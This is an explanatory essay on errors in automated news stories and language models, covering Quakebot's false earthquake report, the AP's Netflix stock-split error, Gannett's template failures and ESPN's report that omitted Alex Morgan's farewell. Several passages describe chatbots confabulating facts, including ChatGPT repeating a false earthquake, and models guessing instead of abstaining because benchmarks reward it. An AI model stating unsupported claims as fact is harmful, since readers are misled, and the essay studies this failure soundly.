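# What errors in automated newswriting show about how AI handles unanticipated events

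## How automated news stories are made and what counts as an unanticipated event

Automated newswriting, the production of news text by software, began with weather. *Guide to Automated Journalism* (Graefe, 2016) describes a program from almost half a century earlier that used about eighty prewritten phrases to turn the output of forecasting models into words. Financial news services adopted the method because their clients pay for speed, and general newsrooms followed in the early 2010s. The Los Angeles Times has used software to draft earthquake stories since 2011. The Associated Press began automating its stories on company earnings in July 2014, and by January 2015 it could produce more than 3,000 a quarter, where its staff had written about 300. These programs filled in templates, but since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, journalists have also used language models at every step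 from news gathering to moderation, according to the overview *Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025).

Automated news stories are unusually good evidence of how software handles events it wasn't built for. They are public and dated, and many identify the software that wrote them. The agency's earnings stories, for example, end with a note naming the software company and the data supplier. Newsrooms also publish corrections for some of the errors. Graefe searched the web for the wording of that note together with the word "correction" and got thousands of hits, most of them for minor errors such as the location of a company's head office. But corrections cover only the errors somebody noticed, and a story that leaves out the main event may never be corrected, because every sentence in it is true.

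An unanticipated event is one that the system was not designed or trained to handle. The term also covers a change in what the data mean. People may well have expected the event. For example, a league can announce a new scoring rule a year ahead, and the software will still get the results wrong if no one updates the code.

### From feed to sentence

Rule-based generation fills prewritten templates with data, following rules that people also wrote in advance. *Automated Content Production*, a book chapter on newsroom software, compares the simplest versions to Mad Libs, the game of filling in blanks in a ready-made story. The standard design has three stages. Document planning selects and orders the facts, microplanning chooses the words, and realisation produces grammatical text. Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2025) adds two earlier steps, finding patterns in the raw numbers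 and interpreting them. A weather forecast needs both steps, but an earthquake notice barely needs them because the seismologists' software has already turned the sensor readings into a magnitude and a place.

Suppose a seismic network sends out this record early one Tuesday. The town, like the rest of the example, is invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | 4.4 |
| Depth | 6 km |
| Location | 7 km north-west of Harrow Bend |
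| Time | Tuesday, 06:12 |
| Type | earthquake |
| Status | automatic |

The stream of such records is the feed. The newsroom's template has two sentences, with slots in curly brackets:

> {A or An} {depth word} earthquake of magnitude {magnitude} struck {distance} {direction} of {town} on {day} {part of day}, according to the state seismic network. The area has had {count} other {earthquake or earthquakes, to match count} of magnitude 3 or more in the past ten days.

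The program first plans the story. One rule compares the magnitude with the editors' threshold of 3.0 and checks that the location is in the paper's area. Both conditions hold, so the program continues. Another rule puts the magnitude and place in the opening sentence. A third adds the second sentence only if the newsroom's log of earlier notices contains at least one other earthquake nearby, and here it contains two.

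The word choices are just as mechanical. A depth of less than 70 kilometres gives "shallow", 70 to 300 gives "intermediate-depth", and anything more gives "deep". A time between midnight and noon gives "morning". Realisation then applies the grammar, putting "A" before "shallow" but "An" before "intermediate-depth", and using "earthquakes" because the count is two. Commercial systems use the same method. *Evaluation of NMT-Assisted Grammar Transfer* (Madsack, Heininger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a footballer in which one slot takes the number of goals and the next takes the noun "goal", with an instruction to make it agree with that number.

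What readers get is this:

> A shallow earthquake of magnitude 4.4 struck 7 kilometres north-west of Harrow Bend on Tuesday morning, according to the state seismic network. The area has had two other earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in the past ten days.

The Harrow Bend template leaves out one important field, the notice's status. The status "automatic" means that a computer issued the notice and no seismologist has looked at it yet. Real notices carry this warning too. For example, the Southern California Seismic Network's *Recent Earthquakes in California and Nevada* (2026) includes it on a February notice of a magnitude 1.2 event. Whoever wrote the template didn't decide to hide the warning but gave it no slot, so readers don't see it.

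More ambitious systems score facts for newsworthiness or pick an angle, which is a prewritten storyline such as a comeback or a rout. They still run on rules, which Reiter considers their great strength because developers have complete control and can test and audit everything the system does. But someone has to write and debug every rule, and probably nobody will write one for a case that comes up once in ten years.

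### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text what text is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece to the text so far. Van Miltenburg and Lin describe the usual training. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of words and word fragments from web pages, books and encyclopaedias. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and often refine it again using human preferences. A user then steers the trained model with a prompt, which can contain instructions, examples or whole documents.

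A language model given the Harrow Bend notice and asked for a short news story will very likely produce something similar to the template's story, but smoother. It may also add that there were no immediate reports of damage, because stories about small earthquakes so often include that line. But the notice has no field for damage, and nobody called the fire brigade to ask, so the claim would be unsupported even if it were true.

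A language model of this kind turns data into text in a single step. Reiter points out that it still has to select which facts to include and how to word them, but those decisions are hidden inside the network. When the model produces a bad sentence, there is no single rule responsible that a programmer could find, as there is with a template.

Without documents in the prompt, the model can draw only on its training data, which contain nothing after a date called the knowledge cutoff. Many chatbots can get past this limit with web search, in which the system fetches pages and adds them to the prompt for the model to write from. The decision whether to search for a given question is usually automatic and is known as search routing.

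What happens when a model has to write about something its training did not cover? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a partial answer in the form of a bound. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors, and the model's own probabilities do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For a model fresh from pretraining, they prove that

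error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's confidence is from how often it is right. Both correction terms tend to be small. A birthday, for instance, has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ low. So where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will write false ones. A related result is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Events after the cutoff do not appear in that text at all.

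A model can avoid making things up despite the bound. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Later training can move a model some way in that direction. The theory also covers systems with retrieval, such as web search.

A template can produce only the sentences its author foresaw, so it can't report a bridge collapse unless the author planned for one. A language model can produce any sentence, which lets it describe an unforeseen collapse but also report one that never happened.

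### Four kinds of surprise

Some unanticipated events are just extreme values in a familiar field. Suppose a youth football match ends 31–0. The feed's goals field accepts 31, but the template's author wrote the line for big wins with 5–0 in mind, so the story reports that Northfield "won comfortably". This kind of event is the easiest to catch, because a rule can compare each value with its usual range. The rule's author doesn't need to foresee this particular score, only that some score will eventually fall far outside that range.

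A data field's meaning can also change while its format stays the same. For example, a league might start settling draws with penalty shoot-outs, a change every club has known about since spring, and the data supplier might add the penalties to the score. A 1–1 draw with a 5–4 shoot-out would then arrive as 6–5, and the software would write it up as an eleven-goal thriller. A range check may well miss the error, because six and five are high but possible scores.

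False input that looks valid is even harder to catch. If an election clerk types 4,120 votes instead of the 1,420 on the tally sheet, the story can name the wrong winner. If the data feed also includes turnout, comparing it with the total number of votes might reveal the error. Otherwise, catching the error requires a second source or a person who can check the tally sheet.

Other unanticipated events don't appear in any data field. If the earthquake brings down the road bridge at Harrow Bend, every value in the notice stays the same. A more detailed feed would not necessarily help. The machine-readable feed of the United States Geological Survey (USGS) lists 25 properties for each earthquake, including a tsunami marker and an alert level, but none of them records whether a bridge has collapsed. Checking the data can't reveal this kind of event because the data contain no information about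 it.

Versions of all four also occur with language models. A document given to the model can contain a figure far outside the range in its training text. A phrase like "the prime minister" can refer to one person in the training text and to another today. A web page that the model fetches can be wrong. For a model without search, any event after the training cutoff is like one that no data field records.

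*Automated Content Production* makes the sweeping claim that automated systems "don't know what they don't know". This seems right for templates, except where someone has written range checks. It applies less well to language models. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity, and its answers to questions about its own certainty, help predict whether it is correct. This suggests that the model has some internal signal that a case is unfamiliar, but not whether that signal affects what it writes.

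### Four responses

The mildest way for a system to handle an unanticipated event is to flag it. The program could publish the 31–0 story and email the sports desk that the margin is the largest in its log. A novelty flag like this can also go to readers, for example as a line under an earthquake story saying that no seismologist has reviewed the figures.

In deferral, the system goes further and withholds the output or passes the case to a person or another source. For example, if a candidate's votes exceed the number of registered voters, the program publishes nothing and puts the draft in an editor's queue. Newsrooms write these conditions in advance as hold rules. The closest equivalent in a language model is abstention, where the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or confidence.

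These models tend to guess rather than abstain, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how they are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise similar model that sometimes abstains. Developers can change this incentive during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, its tests included a standard set of mathematics problems, whose answers do not change with events, so the result may not carry over to news.

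An error of omission occurs when a story is accurate in what it includes but leaves out the most important fact. The two sentences about Harrow Bend are a pure example, because they are published unchanged and don't mention that the bridge has fallen into the river.

Confabulation, usually called hallucination in the field, is fluent text that states as fact something the system's inputs do not support. A chatbot with an old training cutoff and no search, asked who won yesterday's mayoral election in Harrow Bend, may answer that the sitting mayor won with 54 per cent of the vote. Van Miltenburg and Lin write that rule-based systems do not hallucinate. This holds as long as every claim in a sentence comes from a slot. If a template's fixed wording for a home win includes the claim that the home fans left happy, the system will write that even when the stadium was empty.

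The clerk's 4,120 votes fit none of the four responses. The input supports the sentence, so the program made nothing up, and it had no better figure to leave out. It repeated a false figure from the feed, and in such cases the question is whether any step before publication could have flagged or stopped the story.

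## Errors from wrong or changed data

On 21 June 2017 the Los Angeles Times reported that an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 had struck off Santa Barbara. The earthquake had actually happened in 1925. The story came from a program called Quakebot. According to Beaujon (2014), Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the paper, began writing Quakebot after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The program takes in USGS notification emails, copies the values into a template and puts the result into the paper's publishing system.

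Its stories looked much like the Harrow Bend one, including the sentence about the past ten days. An example from March 2014, which Slate printed in full, reported a magnitude 4.7 earthquake five miles from Westwood, California, and 348 miles from Sacramento. This works well enough for a real earthquake. Schwencke thought the Westwood story was online within three minutes, and reporters then gathered information that the email could not contain.

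### How 1925 became 2025

The 2017 error began when researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) corrected the location of the 1925 earthquake in the USGS database, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). A seismologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara had told the USGS that the location was wrong. The researchers entered the new location correctly, but the scripts that send notifications used Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970. The Caltech seismologist Egill Hauksson told the Times that "1925 wrapped around in the software and became 2025". The system treated the edited record as a new earthquake and emailed it to subscribers.

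Hauksson's explanation is probably incomplete. In Unix time, 29 June 1925 is about minus 1.4 billion seconds. Losing the minus sign would give a date in 2014, and the usual overflow of a 32-bit counter would give one in 2061. A shift of exactly a hundred years suggests instead that one step shortened the year to "25" and a later step expanded it to 2025. Route Fifty's description of the fault as a "Y2K-type glitch" fits this, since Y2K faults came from storing years as two digits.

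The email went out at about 4:51 p.m. Pacific time with the date June 29, 2025 in its subject line, and the Times published a story and a tweet at 4:52, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017). The USGS announced on Twitter shortly afterwards that the alert was false. It posted a fuller statement within half an hour and emailed a correction titled "Event deleted notification" after about an hour, Rappler reported.

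Accounts differ on how quickly the paper retracted its story. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) puts the retraction 20 minutes after the story. The Times's change log, which iMediaEthics reproduced, lists a 4:55 p.m. update calling the report erroneous. If the log is right, the story went uncorrected for about three minutes.

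### Checks that would have caught it

The simplest check is to compare the time of the earthquake with the current time. According to Business Insider's *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles*, Quakebot ran through a checklist before it wrote anything, but the checks concerned location and magnitude. A magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara passes both checks.

The template may have made the error harder to notice. In the Westwood story it had slots for the weekday and the hour but none for the year, so a story on the same pattern would have left out the one value that revealed the error. *California earthquake alarm sounded* (2017), a BBC story, reports that few news organisations reacted directly, because the email gave the year as 2025.

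Quakebot could also have checked the USGS website, where the earthquake never appeared, according to the Associated Press' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. This would have worked in 2017, but it is less reliable as a general safeguard because the website and the emails come from the same agency, and a bad reading can easily reach both.

Reports of shaking are independent of the agency. The Associated Press pointed out that tweets from people who have felt an earthquake usually arrive before the official alert, and millions would have felt this one. In an update the next day, the Times explained that the Los Angeles area would have felt a real earthquake before the notifications reached anyone's inbox, so staff there could tell without checking Twitter. Software would have to wait and count messages, which would delay its report. The method also works only for large earthquakes near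 towns, because a lack of messages about a magnitude 3.7 far offshore wouldn't show that the alert was false.

Nobody could reasonably have written a rule for an old earthquake reappearing with a new date. Justin Pressfield, a USGS spokesman, couldn't recall a similar error in his time at the agency. But a more general rule, to hold any story unless the earthquake happened within the past hour, would have stopped this one, even if the software had kept the year as 1925. It would also have caught most other faults in the time field, including ones nobody has seen yet.

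### Did an editor see the story?

In 2014 Schwencke told Business Insider that Quakebot published a story by itself if an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 struck Los Angeles. Stories about anything smaller went to the copy desk, where editors decided whether to post them. Slate and *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014) mentioned only drafts that waited for a person. The accounts are compatible if those two reports were describing how Quakebot handled the magnitude 4.7 Westwood earthquake.

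The Times described the process differently after the 2017 error, when a spokesperson told iMediaEthics, "An editor reviews each Quakebot before it is published." But the Anchorage Daily News article, which was written at The Washington Post, reported that the Times published the story automatically one minute after the alert. The Times's own tweets describe an "automated tweet" and an algorithm that writes stories automatically, but they don't make clear whether a person or the software published the story.

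The one-minute gap suggests automatic publication, but an editor who trusted the program could have glanced over the story and published it in that time, as Schwencke did with the Westwood story. The 2014 rule doesn't settle the question either, because the paper may have changed it in the meantime, and Schwencke's example was an earthquake in Los Angeles rather than one off Santa Barbara.

Both possibilities show a weakness in the safeguard. If the old rule still applied, the paper let stories about big earthquakes run without an editor because readers want that news fastest, but those are also the stories where a false report would frighten the most people. If an editor did approve the story, they passed a report of a major earthquake that nobody in the building had felt, based on an email dated eight years in the future.

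### False earthquakes before and since

Schwencke knew that USGS notices could be wrong, and he told Slate in 2014 that Quakebot sometimes wrote a story from a false alert. Large earthquakes elsewhere are a known cause of false alerts. For example, waves from a strong aftershock in Japan can reach sensors in California, where software can misread them as a small local earthquake. The USGS usually retracts such readings quickly, and Beaujon reported that Quakebot alerted copy editors to the retractions. That warning depended on the USGS finding the error first.

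The Sacramento Bee's software had no working equivalent in March 2026. On the evening of 23 March, the USGS detection system registered several earthquakes in northern California that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The Bee's "CA Earthquake Bot" wrote them up. The USGS soon deleted the events, but SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) found the stories still online three days later, with links to USGS pages that no longer existed. Checking the USGS site before publication might well have missed the error, because the false events appeared there for a time, but checking again an hour later would have caught it.

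That week the paper's wildfire program also reported a fire in Ventura County, California, that did not exist. SFist suggested that the software had confused it with a 500-acre fire in Valencia County, New Mexico. California's fire agency noticed the error and told the paper. In its correction, the paper blamed "a system error from data provided by the National Interagency Fire Center". This doesn't make clear whether the centre sent the wrong county or the program misread it. If the feed included coordinates, comparing them with Ventura County's boundaries would have caught the error either way.

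Reports of small false earthquakes, like the Bee's, can stay online because they alarm nobody. But on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the USGS system that warns people a few seconds before shaking reaches them, sent out an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones as far away as San Francisco received the alert.

To guard against such errors, ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, before it can issue an alert, as its chief scientist Jeff McGuire explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). That morning it received false readings from five. In its preliminary analysis, USGS (2026) traced three of them to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the data centres, the fourth to a broken seismometer, and the fifth to local noise in a built-up area.

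Requiring four sensors is a good safeguard as long as they fail separately. Here one communications problem supplied three of the four readings, so one more unlucky reading was enough to meet the requirement, and there were two. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab told Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, that the software should have discarded the bad data and that this was the first mistaken warning since ShakeAlert began issuing alerts in October 2019. Staff on watch checked the data and removed the event, but only after the alert had gone out. A news story, unlike an early warning, can wait for a person to check it.

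On 24 August 2026, five seconds after an earthquake began in Sichuan, a laboratory in Chengdu called the Institute of Care-Life issued an alert that put its magnitude at 7.7. The laboratory's estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that, according to Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026). China's official network measured 4.7. Each whole step in magnitude means ground waves ten times larger, so the first alert overstated their size about a thousandfold. A program that waited ten seconds before publishing would have reported a minor local earthquake instead of a catastrophe.

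In October, Japan's warning system announced a magnitude 9.9 earthquake and withdrew the alert after eight minutes, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). A newsroom that waited ten seconds before publishing would still have reported the earthquake. A simple upper limit on magnitude would have stopped the report, since the largest earthquake ever recorded was a 9.5, but it would not have helped in Sichuan, where a magnitude 7.7 earthquake is possible.

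Language models can also pick up false earthquake reports from the web. In *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, Stanley, Wardle and McBride asked several chatbots about a real magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Malibu in September 2024. The chatbots answered accurately when the prompt gave the date and magnitude. But when asked only what people could learn from "the Malibu earthquake", ChatGPT drew lessons from the damage caused by a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in March 2024, which never happened and which it had picked up from a false article. Claude abstained on the same question, replying that it did not have enough information. This was a better response than Quakebot's, but it comes from a single case study, and the researchers warn that nobody can replicate chatbot results exactly.

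### A stock split reported as a crash

The AP's automated story on Netflix of 15 July 2015 was wrong, though its data feed may not have contained a single false number. Netflix released its quarterly results on the first day that its shares traded after a 7-for-1 split, which turned each share into seven worth a seventh as much and left shareholders no richer or poorer. The price was about $700 on Tuesday and about $98 on Wednesday, according to Business Insider's *Humans*. The AP story reported that Netflix shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year", when, adjusted for the split, they had more than doubled.

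Published prices are enough to reconstruct the calculation. In *Correction*, the amended version of a human-written AP story on the same results, Liedtke reports that the shares rose $9.71 to $107.84 after the market closed, so the closing price was $98.13. If that was 71 per cent below the price at the start of the year, the earlier price was 98.13 ÷ 0.29, or roughly $338. But this compares the price of a new share with that of an old one.

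| Comparison | Start of 2015 | Close on 15 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share against new share, as in the AP story | $338 | $98.13 | −71% |
| Both in new shares | $48 | $98.13 | +103% |
| Both in old shares | $338 | $687 | +103% |

The correction doesn't require the starting price. A 71 per cent fall leaves each share at 0.29 of the original price, but each old share became seven new ones, so the holding is worth 7 × 0.29 = 2.03 times its original value, a little over double.

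The same story also got the earnings wrong, as Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* described. Its headline said Netflix had missed Wall Street's forecasts, and the story compared a profit of 6 cents a share with a forecast of 32 cents. The profit was per new share, but the forecast seems to have been per old share. Dividing 32 by seven gives about 4.6 cents, close to the 4-cent forecast that other outlets reported. Netflix had beaten expectations, but readers of the Los Angeles Times and CNBC, which both carried the AP story, read the opposite until the story was corrected.

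Lou Ferrara, the AP vice president in charge of business news, said that day that the agency didn't yet know which step had failed. The data supplier may have sent forecasts and old prices without adjusting them, or the software may have ignored an adjustment in the feed; the prices are consistent with either explanation.

A range check on the year's change could easily have missed the error, because shares sometimes fall 71 per cent in half a year. A check on the one-day change would have been much more likely to catch it, because the price fell 86 per cent overnight, from about $700 to $98. The new price was almost exactly a seventh of the old one, as expected after a 7-for-1 split. Checking a calendar of splits would have been better still, since companies announce them in advance.

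Liedtke's story also needed a correction because of the split. It originally said the split had happened the previous week, but the stock first traded at the new price that Wednesday. Liedtke knew about the split but got its date wrong. That error didn't affect his report that the stock had more than doubled that year, whereas the automated story reported a good quarter and a good year as bad ones.

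Ferrara argued that if the software had pulled in the wrong numbers, this would be "no different than when a human makes an error". That is true for a reader of that one story, but a reporter who gets one company's split wrong may well get the next one right, whereas the software will repeat the mistake for every company that splits its shares until someone changes the feed or the code.

### Slots that stayed empty

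Data can also be missing, and a template may then print the name of the empty slot. For several days in August 2023, the Columbus Dispatch and other newspapers of the US chain Gannett published dozens of high-school sports reports by LedeAI, whose software turns simple score data into stories. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) describes one about a boys' soccer match between Worthington Christian and Westerville North that had the slot names WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT, in double square brackets, where the teams' nicknames should have been.

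The accounts don't explain why the slots stayed empty. The nicknames may have been absent from the data, or someone may have misspelt a slot name in the template. In either case, a simple hold rule could block any story that still contains double square brackets. Programmers can also usually set template software to stop with an error when a value is missing.

The error would have been worse if the program had filled the gap with a likely nickname, such as "Eagles" or "Tigers". The sentence would then have read smoothly, and only people at the two schools could have recognised it as wrong. The brackets accidentally worked as a novelty flag, and readers were apparently the first to see it.

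Most of the mockery was about the wording of stories whose facts nobody disputed. The Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* (2023) quotes a scoreboard that "was in hibernation in the fourth quarter" and a football match that was a "close encounter of the athletic kind". KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* adds that many reports shared identical language and repeated the date of the match several times within a few paragraphs. The data did not cause these faults, but they suggest that the templates had hardly been tested on real results.

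The Dispatch's published principles required staff to verify AI-generated content before using it in reporting. Gannett didn't answer when Axios asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the LedeAI stories before publishing them. Probably no one had read the soccer report, since the error was in its first sentence. Gannett paused the experiment in every market that had used it and added a note to several stories saying it had updated them "to correct errors in coding, programming or style".

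### Warnings that never varied

The false Quakebot, Bee and Netflix stories read exactly like true ones. Quakebot's template named the USGS as its source and ended with a note that an algorithm had written the post. But the note appeared under every story, true or false, so it gave readers no reason to doubt one more than another. The USGS emails have the same weakness, because their warning that no seismologist has reviewed the information also appears in emails about real earthquakes.

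Both programs already had most of what they needed to alert an editor only when something looked odd. Quakebot kept a record of earlier earthquakes, which its template used for a sentence about the past ten days, and a magnitude 6.8 off Santa Barbara would have stood out in that record. The AP's software had figures showing a profit of less than a fifth of the forecast. Neither value proves an error, but each would have justified a message to an editor. As far as the published accounts show, neither program sent one.

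After publishing false earthquake reports in March 2026, the Sacramento Bee changed its note about the program that wrote them. The old note described the program as "software that analyzes structured information" and joked that no human journalist "was harmed in this experiment". In the new note, the newspaper says that journalists created, reviewed and edited the templates. But the templates had worked as intended. The false earthquakes came from the data, which the new note doesn't mention.

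## Events the data did not contain

The false earthquake reports and the Netflix story contained wrong figures, but a story can also miss the main news when every figure is right. Sometimes the software has the most important fact but gives it too little weight, and sometimes the fact is missing from the data feed. These faults need different remedies, and telling them apart requires some idea of how the software decides what to put first in a story.

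### How software picks a lead

In 2009 two graduate students at Northwestern University built StatsMonkey, a program that wrote baseball reports from the play-by-play record and the box score, the table of each player's statistics. It chose one or more narrative arcs to suit the numbers, according to Northwestern's *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business*. The company Narrative Science grew out of work at the same university, and its chief technology officer, Kristian Hammond, explained the method to Paskin (2010) in *The Future of Journalism?*. The program first checks whether each play changed the score or the leader, or set up a play that did. It then looks for an angle that fits, such as a surprise victory, a rout or a back-and-forth game. Some content is compulsory whatever else happened, such as the pitcher's performance in a baseball report.

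Hammond gave no formula for surprise, but a simple one exists:

rarity = −log₂(p)

Here p is the share of earlier matches in which the same thing happened, and the score is in bits. Something that happens in half of all matches scores 1 bit. Each time p halves, the score rises by 1 bit, so a one-in-a-thousand event scores about 10.

In an invented match, Northfield trails Harrow Bend 2–0 at home but wins 3–2, with its goalkeeper scoring the winning goal. The program has a log of 2,000 earlier matches.

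| Fact | Earlier matches | Rarity in bits | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home team won | 900 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| The winners had trailed by two goals | 40 | 5.6 | 1 | 5.6 |
| A goalkeeper scored | 2 | 10.0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Exactly 1,111 people attended | 1 | 11.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The attendance is the rarest fact in the table, but readers have little interest in it. If a program compares 1,000 separate statistics with past matches, about one per match should be a one-in-a-thousand value by chance. So the program multiplies each fact's rarity by a weight for size, meaning how much the fact mattered to the match. Editors set the weights by hand here, but in baseball a program can calculate them. Graefe notes that statistical models can update each team's chance of winning throughout a game, and a play that moves that chance from 20 to 70 per cent clearly mattered.

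Two angles fit the Northfield match. "Comeback" requires the winners to have trailed by at least two goals, and "unlikely hero" requires a fact about one player with a score above 8. If each angle takes the score of its strongest fact, the hero wins by 10.0 to 5.6 and the comeback goes into a subordinate clause:

> Goalkeeper Ivo Marsh scored the winner as Northfield came from two goals down to beat Harrow Bend 3–2.

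A value that has never occurred has an estimated probability of zero, which makes its score infinite. Programmers usually avoid this by adding a small number to every count. The new value then gets a very high score, which is what an editor would want.

*Finding and Expressing News From Structured Data* (Leppänen, Munezero and colleagues, 2017) describes the scoring method of a system that covered Finland's municipal elections in April 2017. The method multiplies a fact's outlierness by its general interest and by its interest to the particular reader. Outlierness, which corresponds to the rarity score, is the distance between a value and the median, divided by the spread of the middle half of the values, with a reduction for large data sets. On this measure, 5,321 votes can score high in a community of 10,000 voters and low in Helsinki. The system could open with whichever fact scored highest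 because its templates were single short sentences, whereas a template for a whole story fixes the order in advance.

The software left out two parts of the design. The formula originally had a fourth factor, topicality, which depended partly on what the public was talking about. Leppänen and colleagues dropped it because they judged that following public debate was too hard for a program. They also wrote that a candidate's fame could make an ordinary result interesting. But their weights for general interest depended only on the type of place, entrant and number, so 200 votes for a celebrity were weighted the same as 200 votes for any other candidate.

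### A perfect game and ten goals

In baseball, a pitcher throws a perfect game by getting 27 batters out without letting any reach base. Brookings' *Nearly perfect (baseball)* counted 23 in more than 200,000 major-league games. The chance of a perfect game in any given game is therefore about the same as the chance of tossing 13 heads in a row.

Will Roberts pitched a perfect game for the University of Virginia against George Washington University on 29 March 2011. It was the eighth nine-inning perfect game in the top division of US college baseball since 1957, according to Virginia Sports' *Will Roberts Throws First Perfect Game in Virginia History* (2011). The report on George Washington's website, reproduced in *How to Bury the Lede* (2011), opened with the claim that George Washington had "held No. 1 Virginia to just two runs". The perfect game appeared in the seventh of eight paragraphs.

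Writers at the sports site Deadspin wrongly assumed that software had produced this report. KPBS's *Big Swing* reported that a person wrote it for the university's athletic department. iMediaEthics' *NPR Wrong?* added that the text was a press release rather than sports journalism, and quoted the department's information director, Dave Lubeski, saying that its business was "to promote our athletes and our team". The writer evidently knew about the perfect game and how rare it was, since the seventh paragraph mentioned both. Cistulli, in *Exercise in Style*, pointed out that George Washington's fans might prefer to forget the game.

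Narrative Science took Deadspin's guess as an insult. It got the game's statistics from the university and ran them through its software. The resulting story opened with the news that Roberts "threw a perfect game to carry Virginia to a 2-0 victory". Deadspin conceded that the software had written the better story.

Narrative Science's test was weaker than it sounds because the right answer was already known. The Washington Times (2011) had mocked the buried lead on 3 April, and Narrative Science ran the test only after the omission had become notorious. None of the accounts suggests that anyone adjusted the program to get the result, but a fair test would have used a batch of games that nobody had picked for their outcome.

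A perfect game is rare, but it can be anticipated. Baseball defines it exactly, as 27 batters and 27 outs, so a programmer can write the rule years before it is needed. The story KPBS printed also left out a fact from the press release, that only seven other college pitchers had thrown a nine-inning perfect game since 1957. A box score doesn't include historical records, so the program would have needed a second source for that.

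Narrative Science produced two stories. The perfect game appeared in the first paragraph of the neutral one, but not until the third paragraph of the one for George Washington fans, according to Techdirt's *Robot Journalist Writes A Better Story On College Baseball Perfect Game* (2011). Software can therefore find the main fact and still bury it if its instructions favour one team. Hammond told Paskin that the Big Ten Network, a college sports channel, similarly asked for something nice about the Big Ten team even when that team lost.

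The local media company Östgöta Media launched the Swedish site Klackspark in 2016 to cover every football match in the province of Östergötland, from the major leagues down to the neighbourhood divisions. Software writes and publishes a summary of about a hundred words for each match, and alerts the site's fourteen sports reporters when something in a lower-league match looks unusual. When a girl scored ten goals in one match, a reporter phoned her and wrote an article that was among the site's most read that week, the publisher Nils Olauson says in *Automated Content Production*.

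The alert is a novelty flag, and it worked even though the software had no data about the player except her goals. Software needs a specific definition to detect a perfect game, but a simple range check on individual totals would have caught the ten goals.

### Alex Morgan's last match

On Thursday 5 September 2024 the US footballer Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups, announced that she was pregnant and retiring. She played her last match that Sunday, for the San Diego Wave against the North Carolina Courage. The broadcaster ESPN began publishing AI-written reports on the women's league that same weekend.

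ESPN posted its report of the match at 8:52 p.m. Eastern time. Awful Announcing (2024) found that the 215-word report described the goals in San Diego's 4–1 defeat and called Morgan's teammate Kennedy Wesley "the standout player", but didn't mention Morgan. ABC News' *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500* opened with her walking off in tears and gave the score only after a dozen paragraphs about her farewell and career. The farewell would not have surprised anyone following the league, whose commissioner said that 12,000 tickets had sold in a single day after people learned it was her last match.

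The report probably left out Morgan's retirement because it was not in the match data, but parts of her farewell should have been. According to ABC News, Morgan started as captain, took a penalty that the goalkeeper saved and left the field after 13 minutes. It was her 150th appearance in the league. Match data usually include penalties and substitutions, and it must be rare for a captain to leave that early. A rarity score might therefore have put Morgan in the report without any information about her retirement. It would not have explained why she left, and a program that guessed the reason would probably have guessed an injury.

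The software may even have had information about the farewell and left it out. When ESPN launched the service, it said the software writes from "event data and/or transcripts". A transcript of the match broadcast would almost certainly have included commentators talking about the farewell, but we can't tell from ESPN's general description whether the software was given one that night.

ESPN had promised that a human editor would review every report "to ensure quality and accuracy". Awful Announcing could not tell whether the editor overlooked Morgan's absence from the report or thought it didn't matter. Someone who only compared the text with the match statistics would have found nothing to correct. To catch the omission, the editor had to know from another source what the report should have contained.

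ESPN added a mention of Morgan at 8:59 the next morning, about twelve hours after publication. ESPN doesn't seem to have changed its basic procedure. By July 2026 it was also using AI to report on college baseball and softball and on two lesser basketball competitions, according to Front Office Sports' *ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article* (2026). After a headline named the losing team as the winner, an error ESPN blamed on the editor, a spokesperson said that an editor still read every article and published it by hand.

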